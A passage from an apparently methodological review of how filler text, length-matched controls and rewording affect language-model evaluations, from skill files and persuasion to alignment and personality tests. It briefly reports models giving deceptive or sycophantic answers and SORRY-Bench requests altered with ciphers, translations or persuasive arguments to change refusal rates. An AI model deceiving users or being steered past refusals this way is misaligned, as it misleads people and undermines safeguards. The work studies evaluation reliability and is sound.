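The smallest model gained the most, and the paper argues that the added positions make up for its limited capacity. But the test uses likelihood scoring, so filler could raise a small model's score without any extra reasoning, just by weakening its bias towards certain answer letters. The largest model also had little room to improve. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, lost two to three points on MMLU with every number of spaces tested, so small models don't always benefit.

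The collapse at 2,048 spaces agrees with the earlier evidence that very long runs of spaces are harmful in themselves. Placement mattered here too. On mathematics problems, filler after "Answer:" was much worse than filler before it, because a model is likely to follow a row of fillers with another one. Filler works partly because the prompt still ends by asking for an answer.

The same paper followed OLMo-2 13B through its training. Adding 64 line breaks lowered the model's ARC accuracy for most of pretraining, and accuracy matched the baseline only near the end. At every stage of instruction tuning, the line breaks raised accuracy by about one point. This suggests that a model can learn to tolerate or use filler through ordinary training, which may partly explain why recent models gain from filler when those of 2023 mostly did not.

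Training models to use filler has been less successful. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for correct products while letting it write filler of its choice. It became much better at multiplication, but the filler made little difference. On a test of 10,000 answers, it scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler, which is well within the noise. They also fine-tuned it on filler sequences written by Opus 4.5. Qwen learned to reproduce the sequences, but its accuracy improved by the same amount whether it wrote them or not.

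## Useful text compared with irrelevant text of equal length

Developers usually add advice, examples or records to a prompt rather than dots, and they want to know whether any improvement comes from the content of that text. The most direct test is to compare it with irrelevant text of the same length.

### Skill files and office supplies

A skill file is a page of instructions that a developer adds to every prompt for a given family of tasks, such as cleaning data. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* tests four skill files, which cover data preparation, database queries, statistical analysis and reporting. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all four without human editing. Each contains a step-by-step procedure, worked examples and reference notes.

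The control is the guidance on arranging an office-supply station. It has the same start and end markers as the skill and is within 1% of its length in tokens. The tests covered 56 tasks and nine model configurations, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all since replaced by newer models. Each configuration attempted each task three times per condition and passed the task if at least two attempts were correct, which gives 504 results per condition.

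The pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 66.9% with the office-supply text and 67.5% with the full skill. The next table separates these differences into the filler effect and the content effect.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-supply text minus no skill (filler effect) | −1.4 | −3.4 to +0.6 | 14 | 21 |
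| Skill minus office-supply text (content effect) | +0.6 | −2.2 to +3.4 | 26 | 23 |
| Skill minus no skill (total) | −0.8 | −3.8 to +2.0 | 19 | 23 |

All three intervals include zero. Without the control, a total effect of −0.8 points could mean that the advice helped but the added length cancelled its benefit. The control limits how large those two effects could be. If the advice had raised the score by ten points and the length had lowered it by ten, the office-supply text would have scored far below 66.9%.

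If the office-supply instructions distracted the models, the skill would look better than it is. The skill still led by only 0.6 points, so this possible bias doesn't undermine the null result.

The average hides some variation between the four kinds of task:

| Task | No skill | Office-supply text | Skill | Filler effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 88.9% | 89.7% | 91.3% | +0.8 | +1.6 |
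| Reporting | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Data preparation | 57.1% | 52.4% | 50.8% | −4.7 | −1.6 |
| Statistical analysis | 29.4% | 27.8% | 28.6% | −1.6 | +0.8 |

Each row has 126 results per condition, so a difference of 0.8 points is one result and 1.6 points is two. Only the losses on data preparation are larger than 1.6 points.

The paper suggests that those losses came from advice that conflicted with the task. One task was to fill in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown", but the skill's reference notes recommended filling in missing numbers with the previous value and missing text with "UNKNOWN". A model that had passed with a shorter version of the skill followed the notes and failed.

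Such conflicts clearly happen, but they probably don't explain most of the average loss. The office-supply text contained no advice about data, yet adding it still produced a loss of 4.7 points, compared with 6.3 for the skill. Only two more results were lost with the skill than with irrelevant text of equal length, and an extra instruction to put the task ahead of the skill recovered one. These counts are small, and the two texts may have caused failures for different reasons, but without the irrelevant text as a control, an experimenter would have blamed the whole loss on bad advice.

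The study also deleted sections of the skill to see which were useful. Removing the examples and notes cut the file to about a third of its length and left the pass rate at 67.5%. The deletion changed both length and content, so this comparison alone can't rule out that their effects offset each other.

The result may not extend beyond these four skill files. Without any skill, models passed 28 of the 56 tasks more than 80% of the time and 11 less than 30% of the time, so advice had much chance of changing the outcome on only the other 17. The study also didn't test an expert-written skill, so it doesn't show whether good advice could raise scores on these tasks. It cites an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, in which skills curated by people raised performance by 16.2 points but skills written by models had no overall benefit.

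### Generic prompts on the same subject

Comparing a specific piece of advice with a longer generic prompt about the same task can show whether the advice is better than a general reminder to think about the task. Office-supply instructions can't show this because they are off topic. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) used a longer generic prompt as a control for prompts that help a model judge arguments in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*.

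Their main data come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Each test item pairs a reply that changed the poster's mind with one from the same discussion that did not. When five models simply scored each reply from 1 to 10, they gave the winning reply the higher score only 54–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The strategy prompts split this judgement into six, one for each persuasion strategy, such as attacking someone's reputation or oversimplifying a problem. For each strategy, the model writes an analysis of the reply and then scores it. A program averages the six scores or passes them to a small trained network. Labruna and colleagues report that this improved the predictions.

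The improvement might have come from the prompts being longer and more elaborate, so the researchers added two generic baselines, a simple analysis of persuasiveness and an explicit chain of thought. They also ran a separate control for input length. They interpreted the results as support for the guidance about strategies.

Two procedures with equal input length can still differ in other ways. The strategy method collects six analyses and six scores for each reply. The sum of six whole-number scores from 1 to 10 can take 55 values, compared with 10 for a single score, so ties are rarer. Adding the scores also partly cancels random errors. Six generic scores might bring some of the same benefit without mentioning any strategy. The trained network also learns from 2,746 labelled pairs, an advantage that a longer prompt cannot provide.

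The replies that the model judges can also differ in length. The dataset pairs them by shared vocabulary, which keeps the subject similar but doesn't control for length. If winning replies tend to be longer, a model that gives higher scores to longer texts will look like a good judge of persuasion.

### Empty text in a persuasive message

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, studied how length affects persuasion between two models. One model, the persuader, argues for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The other, the persuadee, sees the question and the argument and replies with a letter. The test includes only questions that the persuadee answered correctly on its own. The persuasion rate is the share of these questions on which it switches to the answer the persuader argued for.

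Letting the persuader write more raised the persuasion rate in most cases. But a longer argument usually contains more reasons, so this result can't separate the effect of length from that of content. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test with Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the persuadee.

Hunyuan writes a chain of thought before its argument. The persuasion rate was 46.3% when Qwen saw only the argument and 65.8% when it also saw the chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues then kept the argument and replaced the chain of thought with other text. Replacements made of padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion each had the same number of tokens as the original reasoning for that question.

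| Text shown with the argument | Persuasion rate | Change from the argument alone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | – |
| Hunyuan's own chain of thought | 65.8% | +19.5 |
| A padding token, repeated | 62.3% | +16.0 |
| Random tokens | 61.6% | +15.3 |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% | +24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning about the question | 32.4% | −13.9 |

With the padding token as the control, the filler effect is 16.0 points and the content effect is 3.5 points. About four-fifths of the apparent benefit of showing the reasoning therefore appeared with padding alone.

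With the repeated conclusion as the control, the content effect is −5.1 points. The repeated conclusion names the answer for Qwen to choose, so it isn't filler. The comparison is between reasoning and bare assertion, and assertion worked better. The fall with Gemini's reasoning shows that content can matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Gemini may also have written something that favoured the correct answer, and its text was not matched for length.

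They then set the length of the replacement text directly.

| Tokens added | Padding token | Random tokens | Repeated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47.0% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| 50 | 49.9% | 57.3% | 64.9% |
| 100 | 52.5% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| 200 | 55.6% | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| 500 | 65.4% | 61.8% | 75.3% |
| 1,000 | 67.8% | 66.2% | 77.1% |

Persuasion rose at every step in all three columns. The first two columns are good evidence that added tokens can increase persuasion without adding reasons. The kind of text also matters at equal length. Twenty padding tokens raised the rate by less than a point, twenty random tokens by 8.4 points, and twenty tokens of the conclusion by 16.0 points.

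Zhao and colleagues also tested repetition separately from length. They fixed the total at 362 tokens, the average length of Hunyuan's reasoning, and varied the number of copies of the conclusion from one to ten, filling the rest with padding. The persuasion rate stayed between 72.4% and 74.9% regardless of the number or position of the copies. These results suggest that stating the conclusion once is enough, although Zhao and colleagues name repetition as a cause of persuasion.

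Combining the experiments gives a rough picture of how the conclusion and the padding work together:

| | Without padding | With padding, about 362 tokens in all |
|---|---|---|
| Without an added conclusion | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| With an added conclusion | 62.3% (20 tokens) | About 73% |

Adding either the extra length or the conclusion raised the rate by 16 points on its own and by about 11 points when the other was already present. Neither alone can explain the whole increase.

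Zhao and colleagues call the effect of empty text a length bias, meaning that models treat longer messages as more convincing. But the padding may instead make Qwen worse at using the question, since it sits between the question and Qwen's answer, and earlier experiments found that text in this position can have that effect. If Qwen became less likely to work out the correct answer, the model might adopt the only answer anyone had proposed. The persuasion rate would then rise even if Qwen didn't find longer messages more convincing. Putting the same padding outside the persuader's message, but still between the question and the answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

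The correct answer was always option A and the persuader always argued for D, so if padding pushed Qwen towards D, that would also count as persuasion. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two letters in their wider comparison of models, the general pattern held but the rates changed. Hunyuan and Qwen also use different tokenizers, so the lengths may not match exactly for Qwen.

### Replacing one record in an agent's memory

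A length-matched control can also reveal a large content effect. *RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one to study the memory of AI assistants. An assistant that talks to the same person for months can't fit every conversation into its prompt, so a program selects which records to keep. The selection may depend on the order in which the program processes the records.

In one example, a user has four records and asks about an experience with budgeting. The program groups all four together and keeps the last one it processes. In the original order, this is a record of later financial activities. In reverse order, it is the only record that answers the question, in which the user described how they enjoyed making a budget.

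Xu and colleagues build the memory in both orders, ask the same question with each, and compare the results. Let $V_f$ and $V_r$ be the sets of records in the prompt after forward and reverse processing, $a_f$ and $a_r$ the model's answers, and $y$ the correct answer. Their first three measures are

$$J = \frac{|V_f \cap V_r|}{|V_f \cup V_r|}, \qquad H = \mathbf{1}[a_f \ne a_r], \qquad \Delta = \mathbf{1}[a_r = y] - \mathbf{1}[a_f = y]$$

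$J$ is the overlap between the two sets of records, from 0 for no shared records to 1 for identical sets. $H$ is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. $\Delta$ is 1 if only the reverse order leads to the correct answer, −1 if only the forward order does, and 0 otherwise.

The fourth measure runs each prompt several times and subtracts the noise floor:

$$D_{\text{res}} = H_{\times} - H_{\text{within}}$$

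$H_{\times}$ is the rate of disagreement between answers from the two orders, and $H_{\text{within}}$ is the rate between repeated answers from the same order. The difference $H_{\times} - H_{\text{within}}$ has an expected value of 0 when the two orders give the same distribution of answers, and 1 when each order always gives one answer and the two answers differ. *JudgeSense* uses the same measure, with the opposite sign, for rewordings of a judge's prompt.

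The two memories can also differ in length, so Xu and colleagues add neutral padding until both prompts have the same number of tokens, as counted by one tokenizer.

Two prompts of equal total length can still have their records at different positions. Suppose one memory is 900 tokens long and the other is 1,000. Putting 100 tokens of padding before the shorter one makes the totals equal, but its first record then starts 100 tokens later than the other's. In one set of tests, Xu and colleagues also arranged the padding so that the records and the question each started at the same position in both prompts.

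In the main tests, the model GPT-5.6 Luna answered 63 questions from 29 simulated users, each with four to seven records. One memory program groups records with similar words and keeps the last record in each group. The other keeps the last three records it processes. The table gives average results with 95% intervals for two kinds of padding.

| Memory program | What the prompts have in common | Padding | $H$ | $\Delta$ |
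|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups similar records | Total length | First | 0.631 (0.484 to 0.772) | 0.480 (0.286 to 0.657) |
| Groups similar records | Total length | Second | 0.528 (0.380 to 0.670) | 0.394 (0.214 to 0.564) |
| Keeps the last three | Total length and offsets | First | 0.564 (0.422 to 0.697) | 0.071 (−0.133 to 0.279) |
| Keeps the last three | Total length and offsets | Second | 0.534 (0.384 to 0.678) | −0.017 (−0.229 to 0.195) |

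Answers differed on more than half the questions in every row, and most of this difference was not rerun noise. With the first kind of padding, $D_{\text{res}}$ was 0.529 (0.361 to 0.690) for the grouping program and 0.493 (0.376 to 0.604) for the program that keeps the last three records. Differences in total length can't explain these results. For the program that keeps the last three records, different starting positions for the records or the question can't explain them either.

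Reversing the order of the history clearly improved accuracy only for the grouping program, which keeps the last record in each group. Useful records tended to come early in these histories, so the program discards them unless it processes the history backwards. With the other program, gains on some questions offset losses on others.

To test whether the lost records mattered, Xu and colleagues chose questions for which one order kept a single supporting record and the other lost it. They then restored that record, replacing an unhelpful one. In the control, they inserted a different record that didn't directly support the answer. All versions had the same number of records and the same total length.

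| Records in the prompt | Accuracy, grouping program (33 questions) | Accuracy, last three records (36 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original selection with the supporting record | 87.5% | 94.0% |
| Original selection without it | 21.0% | 26.9% |
| Supporting record put back | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| Another record put in instead | 28.0% | 16.7% |

The content effect, which is the difference between the last two rows, is 60.1 points for the grouping program (interval 44.2 to 75.6) and 75.0 points for the other program (interval 63.9 to 85.6). The first and third rows show that the rest of the procedure has little effect. For the grouping program, these two rows used identical prompts in 62 of 66 pairs, so the gap between 87.5% and 88.1% is mostly variation between reruns.

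The test's design makes the size of the content effect less surprising. The model answered correctly with the supporting record and guessed without it, scoring close to the 25% expected by chance on four-option questions. The questions were also selected so that a crucial record was always missing, so a better memory program would not usually add 60 points. The experiment is more useful as a check on the method, because it shows that a length-matched comparison can detect a large content effect.

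A content effect also depends on the model. With the grouping program, restoring the supporting record beat the control by 68 to 76 points on three other proprietary models. On the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the advantage was 14.3 points, with an interval from −7.1 to 34.1. The records were the same, so a small content effect doesn't prove that a text contains nothing useful.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test on 24 questions from much longer histories of 38 to 62 sessions. Luna answered all 24 correctly with the supporting session restored and only one with another session in its place.

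### When the extra words are the content

The experimenters above put the text in the prompt, so they could choose its length. But when a prompt makes a model write a longer answer, that extra length is part of the prompt's effect, so comparing only answers of equal length may remove some of what the experimenter wants to measure.

Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, where they had 11 models write vignettes (short case descriptions) of invented patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. They based the vignettes on a psychological theory with five components: traumatic memory, triggers, negative beliefs about oneself or the world, a sense of current threat, and unhelpful strategies such as avoidance.

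Each of the 500 patients had three kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt gave only demographic details, including the type of trauma and the severity of the symptoms. The second added statements that such a patient might make. The full prompt also included a graph of which components were present in the patient and how they influenced one another.

The full vignettes averaged 753 words and the zero-shot ones 682, so a rater might find more of the theory in the full vignettes simply because they are longer. A DeepSeek model acting as the judge found unhelpful strategies in 91% of the full vignettes and 49% of the zero-shot ones, and negative beliefs in 85% and 52%.

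Oren and colleagues checked these differences on pairs of vignettes about the same patient with similar lengths. The median difference in length within a pair was 16 words. They measured the effect of the prompt as

$$d_z = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between the two vignettes in a pair and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences. In the matched pairs, $d_z$ was 0.72 for strategies and 0.53 for negative beliefs.

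We can estimate roughly what the values would be without matching. If the judge's ratings of the two vignettes in a pair were independent, the percentages for strategies would give

$$d_z \approx \frac{0.91 - 0.49}{\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.09 + 0.49 \times 0.51}} \approx 0.73$$

The same calculation gives 0.54 for negative beliefs. Both results are almost equal to the matched values, so length seems to explain very little of either effect.

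The sense of current threat is harder to assess because the raters disagreed about it. The judge's published precision and recall imply that the judge found threat in about 74% of full vignettes and 67% of zero-shot ones. Two clinical experts, who rated a smaller sample, found it in 86% and 19%, respectively. If length matching removed the judge's seven-point difference, the experts' 67-point difference would still need an explanation.

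An effect that disappears after matching vignettes by length may still be real. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vignette can convey a sense of threat only through one 20-word sentence, and that the rest of it is always 680 words long. The full prompt produces this sentence 80% of the time and the zero-shot prompt 50% of the time. Two vignettes have equal lengths only if both contain the sentence or neither does, so the matched pairs show no difference between the prompts, even though the full prompt makes the sentence 30 percentage points more common.

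Matching on length removes the effect because the sentence adds both the content and the length, so pairs of equal length also have equal content. Real vignettes are less extreme because the rest of the text also varies in length. If it varied by hundreds of words, a 20-word sentence would barely affect which vignettes matched, and most of the 30-point difference would remain.

In Oren and colleagues' method, some of the extra length of the full vignettes comes from content that the shorter ones lack. After a model writes a full vignette, a checking step looks for every component and link that the graph specifies. If a link is missing, the model adds a sentence to express it. Most vignettes passed this check at the first attempt, so these additions can't account for all the extra words.

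Matching by length also changes which vignettes are compared. Full vignettes are usually longer, so the matched pairs will tend to include unusually short full vignettes and unusually long zero-shot ones. A short full vignette may be more concise, or it may omit something. Either way, the matched pairs may not represent what the two prompts normally produce.

The right comparison therefore depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a prompt can use the unmatched comparison to find which one produces better vignettes, including any benefit from greater length. Someone who suspects that the raters reward length needs the matched comparison, but has to allow for the content that matching may remove.

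Oren and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't reward length by itself. A judge without access to the graph labeled which of the 20 possible links between components each vignette expressed. The researchers then compared these labels with that patient's graph.

| Prompt | Links in the graph that the judge found, minus links not in the graph that it found |
|---|---|
| Full | 40.8 points |
| Patient statements, no graph | 3.0 points |
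| Zero-shot | 0.5 points |

For the full vignettes, the judge reported about 75% of the links that were in the patient's graph and 35% of those that were not. A longer text might lead a judge to report more links of every kind, but length carries no information about which links are in this patient's graph. The second prompt had the same patient statements and a checking step but no graph, and the difference almost disappeared. Two human raters repeated the test on 150 vignettes without seeing the graphs, and too could recover the specified links only from the full vignettes.

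## Rephrasing alignment and personality tests

Researchers also test how a model behaves, such as whether it lies, flatters the user or describes itself as outgoing. Unlike arithmetic problems, the questions in these tests often have no single correct answer. For example, there are several reasonable replies to someone who asks whether to quit a job. If a model is almost equally likely to give either of two replies, a small change to the prompt can affect which one it gives.

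These tests are also exposed because a few scenarios may have to stand for a general disposition. Suppose a test has $S$ scenarios and runs each one $R$ times. The squared standard error of the model's average score is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{S R}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is how much the model's true rate varies between scenarios and $\sigma_r$ is how much single runs of one scenario vary. With invented values of 30 points for $\sigma_s$ and 50 for $\sigma_r$, two scenarios run 20 times each give a standard error of about 23 points. Running them a million times each would only lower it to 21. Each scenario also comes in one particular wording, so a quirk of that wording can pass for a trait of the model.

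### Repeating the baseline

In 2026, participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, spent five days testing how much wording affects scores on alignment and personality tests. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each base prompt in 26 ways, from typing errors and layout changes to shifts in tone and sentiment, and ran the rewritten prompts on 14 models of widely varying ability.

They ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times. The repeats of the base prompt measure the noise floor.

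| Test | What the judge scored | Base prompts | Shifts from rewording compared with reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honest or not | 2 | Larger for most models, but not clearly |
| APE | Tried to persuade the user or not | 2 | Larger for most models, with some evidence of a real effect |
| A new sycophancy test | Sycophancy from 0 to 1 | 3 | Larger for almost all models |

Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering the user instead of answering independently. The judges were language models, which can add variation of their own. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions changed how many replies it classified as harmful.

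The sycophancy result doesn't show that sycophancy is more sensitive to wording than honesty is. A score between 0 and 1 can register a small shift that a yes-or-no verdict misses, and this test had an extra base prompt. The two yes-or-no tests had very little power. If a model is honest half the time, the standard error of the difference between a variation (eight runs over two base prompts) and the baseline (40 runs) is

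$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{8} + \frac{0.25}{40}} \approx 0.19$$

so a single variation on a single model would have to move the score by about 38 points to stand out from chance. Many scores were close to 0 or 1, where reruns vary less but a shift in one direction has no room to appear.

The repeated baseline matters even more because the participants looked at the size of each shift and ignored its direction. In the same example, a variation with no effect would still appear to move the score by about 15 points on average. Only a comparison with shifts between reruns can show that chance alone produces a shift of that size. For a fair comparison, the reruns must be averaged in groups the same size as those for the variations, since averages over more runs vary less.

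The participants had expected larger models to be less affected, and superficial changes such as typing errors to matter less than changes in tone. Neither pattern appeared consistently. A variation that shifted one model's score often left another's unchanged, or had a different effect on another test. The results are so noisy that they are weak evidence against either hypothesis. The format experiments found smaller spreads in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 than in small models, and they used far more questions.

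One variation, phrasing the request as a hypothetical, did consistently raise sycophancy. The effect was largest in the less capable models, though that trend came mostly from a few weak Llama models. The participants acknowledged that they might be cherry-picking. With 26 variations, 14 models and three tests, there are 1,092 comparisons, and about 55 would pass a 5% significance test by chance alone.

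A hypothetical framing may also change what the user is asking. Suppose one prompt is "I'm going to lend my brother my savings. Good idea?" and another is "Imagine someone lends their brother their savings. Could that be a good idea?" The first requires a judgement on a real plan, while a model can answer the second by describing a case in which the loan would be a good idea. A more agreeable reply to the second could therefore be a sensible response to a different request.

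The project's main weakness is that it used only seven base prompts. If the participants ran every variation of each one as planned, they collected about 12,000 responses, but these cover only seven situations. They say this limits how far the findings generalise. The project gives reasonable evidence that changing the wording can move sycophancy scores more than rerunning the same prompt does, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in alignment tests generally.

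### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) took more care over its paraphrases. Its questions make a model choose what to protect first. In one, steady rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. Each paraphrase had to keep the meaning and the constraints of the task, read as natural English and differ substantially in wording. 262 paraphrases met these requirements, and the researchers found no change of meaning in the 50 they inspected themselves.

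They ran each accepted paraphrase four times and compared the choices with those for the original. The results suggested that the choices were robust to these paraphrases, so behavioural tests can be stable under rewording, though they note that other rewordings could still have an effect. Screening may have helped by removing paraphrases that would have given the model a reason to choose differently. The choice between a watercolour and a dog may also be less finely balanced than a question about someone's private life.

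Even with good paraphrases, a changed answer can be hard to interpret. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that honest answers mostly stayed honest after paraphrasing, while deceptive ones often became honest. The paper attributes this to deception being a less stable state of the model.

Base rates alone could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a model answers honestly 80% of the time on every scenario, whatever the wording. If we ask each question twice, 20% of the honest answers will turn deceptive the second time, and 80% of the deceptive ones will turn honest, even though neither kind of answer is inherently more stable. Deceptive answers in the paper also flipped often when the researchers drew a new answer without paraphrasing, so some of the flips under paraphrase are probably sampling noise.

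If someone collects prompts on which a model misbehaved and then rewords them, the rate of misbehaviour is likely to fall even if the new wording is irrelevant. This is the same selection effect that may have lowered Codex's scores on the altered arithmetic problems. Rerunning the original prompts would show how large a fall to expect from selection alone.

### When the wording is part of the situation

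Users seldom describe a dispute neutrally. They may sound certain, mention that their friends agree, or ask for reassurance. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models the same situations under eight framings. One was neutral, six put a short first-person line of this kind before the situation, and one added an instruction to judge independently.

The situations came from three datasets: requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and statements that rest on an unsupported assumption. A reply counted as sycophantic if it sided with the user. For each situation, the sensitivity score is the share of pairs of framings that lead to different labels. If $s$ of the eight replies are sycophantic, the score is

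$$\text{SPSS} = \frac{s(8-s)}{28}$$

The measure doesn't show how sycophantic a model is, because a model that always sides with the user and one that never does both score zero. The score is highest, at 16/28 or about 0.57, when the replies split evenly. Random variation also raises it. A model that decided by coin toss whether to side with the user would average 0.5 without responding to the framing.

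The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random variation would not favour one direction. Asking for validation or expressing distress often made models more sycophantic, while introducing the opposite view tended to make them less so. Added length can't explain this contrast either, since all of these lines come before the situation and make the prompt slightly longer. Measuring the effect of any one cue against the plain prompt would still need a length-matched control.

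Huang and colleagues argue that a model should adapt its tone to an upset user without changing its judgement of the facts. On that view, these shifts are a fault in the model, but they don't measure sensitivity to irrelevant wording, because a plea for reassurance is evidence of what the user wants.

Writing each cue several ways can help separate its effect from that of its wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) added three paraphrases of each kind of pressure in a sycophancy test for models that process both images and text. Measured in log-odds, the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of the same kind. The two strongest kinds stayed clearly ahead, but paraphrasing made the order of some weaker ones unclear. A single sentence for each kind would have produced a complete ranking, but part of it would have depended on which sentences were chosen.

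Safety tests mix these effects on a larger scale. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, plus 20 altered versions of each request, or 8,800 further prompts. Across more than 50 models, the share of requests fulfilled varied significantly with the alteration. The models are old now (they include Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5), but the breadth of the test makes it much stronger evidence than the ARENA project that refusal rates depend on phrasing.

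However, few of the 20 alterations are as irrelevant as an extra space, though turning an instruction into a question comes close. Some add a persuasive argument, which changes both the content and the length. Others translate the request into a language such as Tamil or put it into a cipher. *SORRY-Bench* counts every reply without substantial help as a refusal, so a model that can't read the cipher would get a higher refusal rate without being any safer.

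### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists measure personality with questionnaires in which people rate statements such as "Is talkative" from 1 to 5. Some researchers give a language model a persona, a short description of an invented person, and have it fill in the questionnaire as that person. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how much the ratings depended on the persona and how much on how the rest of the prompt was written.

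They used five personas and five versions each of the persona wording, the task instruction, the statement wording and the option symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E), which gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ prompts for each statement. The 13 models came from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families and had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory, with 44 statements about general personality, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers darker traits.

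For each prompt, the researchers read off the probability of every rating. To compare two prompts $P$ and $Q$, they used the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability one has to move, times the number of steps it moves. On a five-point scale, this is

$$W_1(P, Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left| F_P(k) - F_Q(k) \right|$$

where $F_P(k)$ is the probability of a rating of $k$ or lower. If one prompt splits the probability evenly between 3 and 4, and another splits it evenly between 4 and 5, the distance is 1. The table gives the average distance between prompts that differ only in the four components that should not matter.

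| Family | Big Five, smallest → largest model | Dark Triad, smallest → largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B → 8B | 0.82 → 0.58 | 0.80 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B | 1.05 → 0.58 | 1.06 → 0.73 |
| Ministral 3, 3B → 14B | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
| Gemma 4, E2B → E4B | 0.54 → 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.88 |

Two prompts with supposedly the same meaning gave ratings at least half a step apart on average. Larger models did better in two families and worse in the other two. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols moved the ratings more than rewording the persona or the statement.

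To compare these shifts with the effect of the persona, Schwager and colleagues calculated the share of variation that each component explains. They compared the squared distances among all prompts, $SS_T$, with those among prompts that share the same version of component $k$, $SS_W(k)$:

$$R_k^2 = \frac{SS_T - SS_W(k)}{SS_T}$$

If all prompts with the same persona gave identical ratings, $SS_W$ would be zero and the persona would explain everything. The artifact share is the part of the explained variation that comes from the other four components:

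$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} R_k^2}{\sum_{k \in A} R_k^2 + R_{\text{persona}}^2}$$

On the Big Five, the artifact share of the explained variation exceeded 50% for some statements, even in the 14-billion-parameter models. On the Dark Triad, the median statement had an artifact share of 80–100% in most models, so the persona accounted for at most a fifth of the explained variation.

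These percentages leave out a large part of the variation. Suppose the persona explains 20% of the total and the four other components together explain 30% (invented figures). The artifact share is 60%, or 30 of those 50 points, but the other half of the total variation comes from combinations of components, as when switching from numbers to letters raises one persona's rating and lowers another's. Much of that variation would also be a problem for the questionnaire, so the artifact share doesn't necessarily overstate how serious the artifacts are.

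The choice of personas also affects the result. If five personas are about equally talkative, an ideal test would give them similar ratings, and the prompt would account for most of the remaining variation. Suppose the persona contributes 10 units of squared distance and the other components contribute 30, so the artifact share is 75%. If the personas were twice as far apart, their contribution would rise to 40 and the share would fall to 43%, even though the model was just as sensitive to the prompt. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may contain too little information about the traits, particularly the dark ones.

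Some of their variants differ in content as well as form. One persona "sometimes procrastinates" over her finances in the original description but carries "the heavy weight of economic pressure" in a rewrite, which could reasonably change how anxious she seems. This probably matters little to the main result, because rewording the persona had one of the smaller effects. The instructions are a bigger concern because changing them had one of the largest effects. One is about 80 words and another about 30, and the statement comes first in some and last in others. One also gives an example, about liking to spend time with others. The experiment shows that the choice of instruction matters, but not whether the effect comes from wording, length or position.

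Reading ratings from token probabilities could also exaggerate the sensitivity, as it did for some multiple-choice tests. The two larger Ministral models put over 30% of their probability on tokens that were not ratings, and the researchers rescaled the rest. But Qwen3 8B put only 0.1% on such tokens, so it would almost always have begun its reply with a rating. Its average distance on the Big Five was still 0.63, which unreadable answers can't explain.

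Schwager and colleagues' original subtitle claimed that such tests measure prompt artifacts and not psychological constructs. The revised version drops that claim and limits its conclusions to the models and questionnaires tested. This fits the evidence better, because the models were small and had their reasoning switched off, and no people answered the same variants for comparison.

Other questionnaires have given somewhat more consistent results. Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested 17 models in the peer-reviewed study *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* and found moderate reliability when they varied the prompts and items of tests for sexism, racism and morality. A test score combines responses to many statements, so shifts in opposite directions can partly cancel. Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging each persona's ratings over all 625 versions of the prompt, but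 have not yet tested whether the averages match how people answer.

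## Choosing and analysing a length control

Averaging over many versions of a prompt, as Schwager and colleagues suggest for personality tests, reduces the influence of any one wording. It can't remove an effect that all the versions share, such as that of a page of added text. To measure that effect, an experimenter needs a control and has to decide which properties of the useful text it should match.

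### What each control holds fixed

The table is for prompts in which the useful text comes between the question and the answer. "Same" means the control matches the prompt that contains the useful text.

| Control | Token count | Position offset | Layout | Fluency | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated baseline | Lower | Answer comes earlier | Original prompt only | Nothing added | None added |
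| Reformatted prompt | Lower, but may differ from the baseline | Answer comes earlier | Changed on purpose | Same words as the baseline | None added |
| Whitespace | Same, if the tokenizer keeps every space | Same | Blank gap | Not prose | None |
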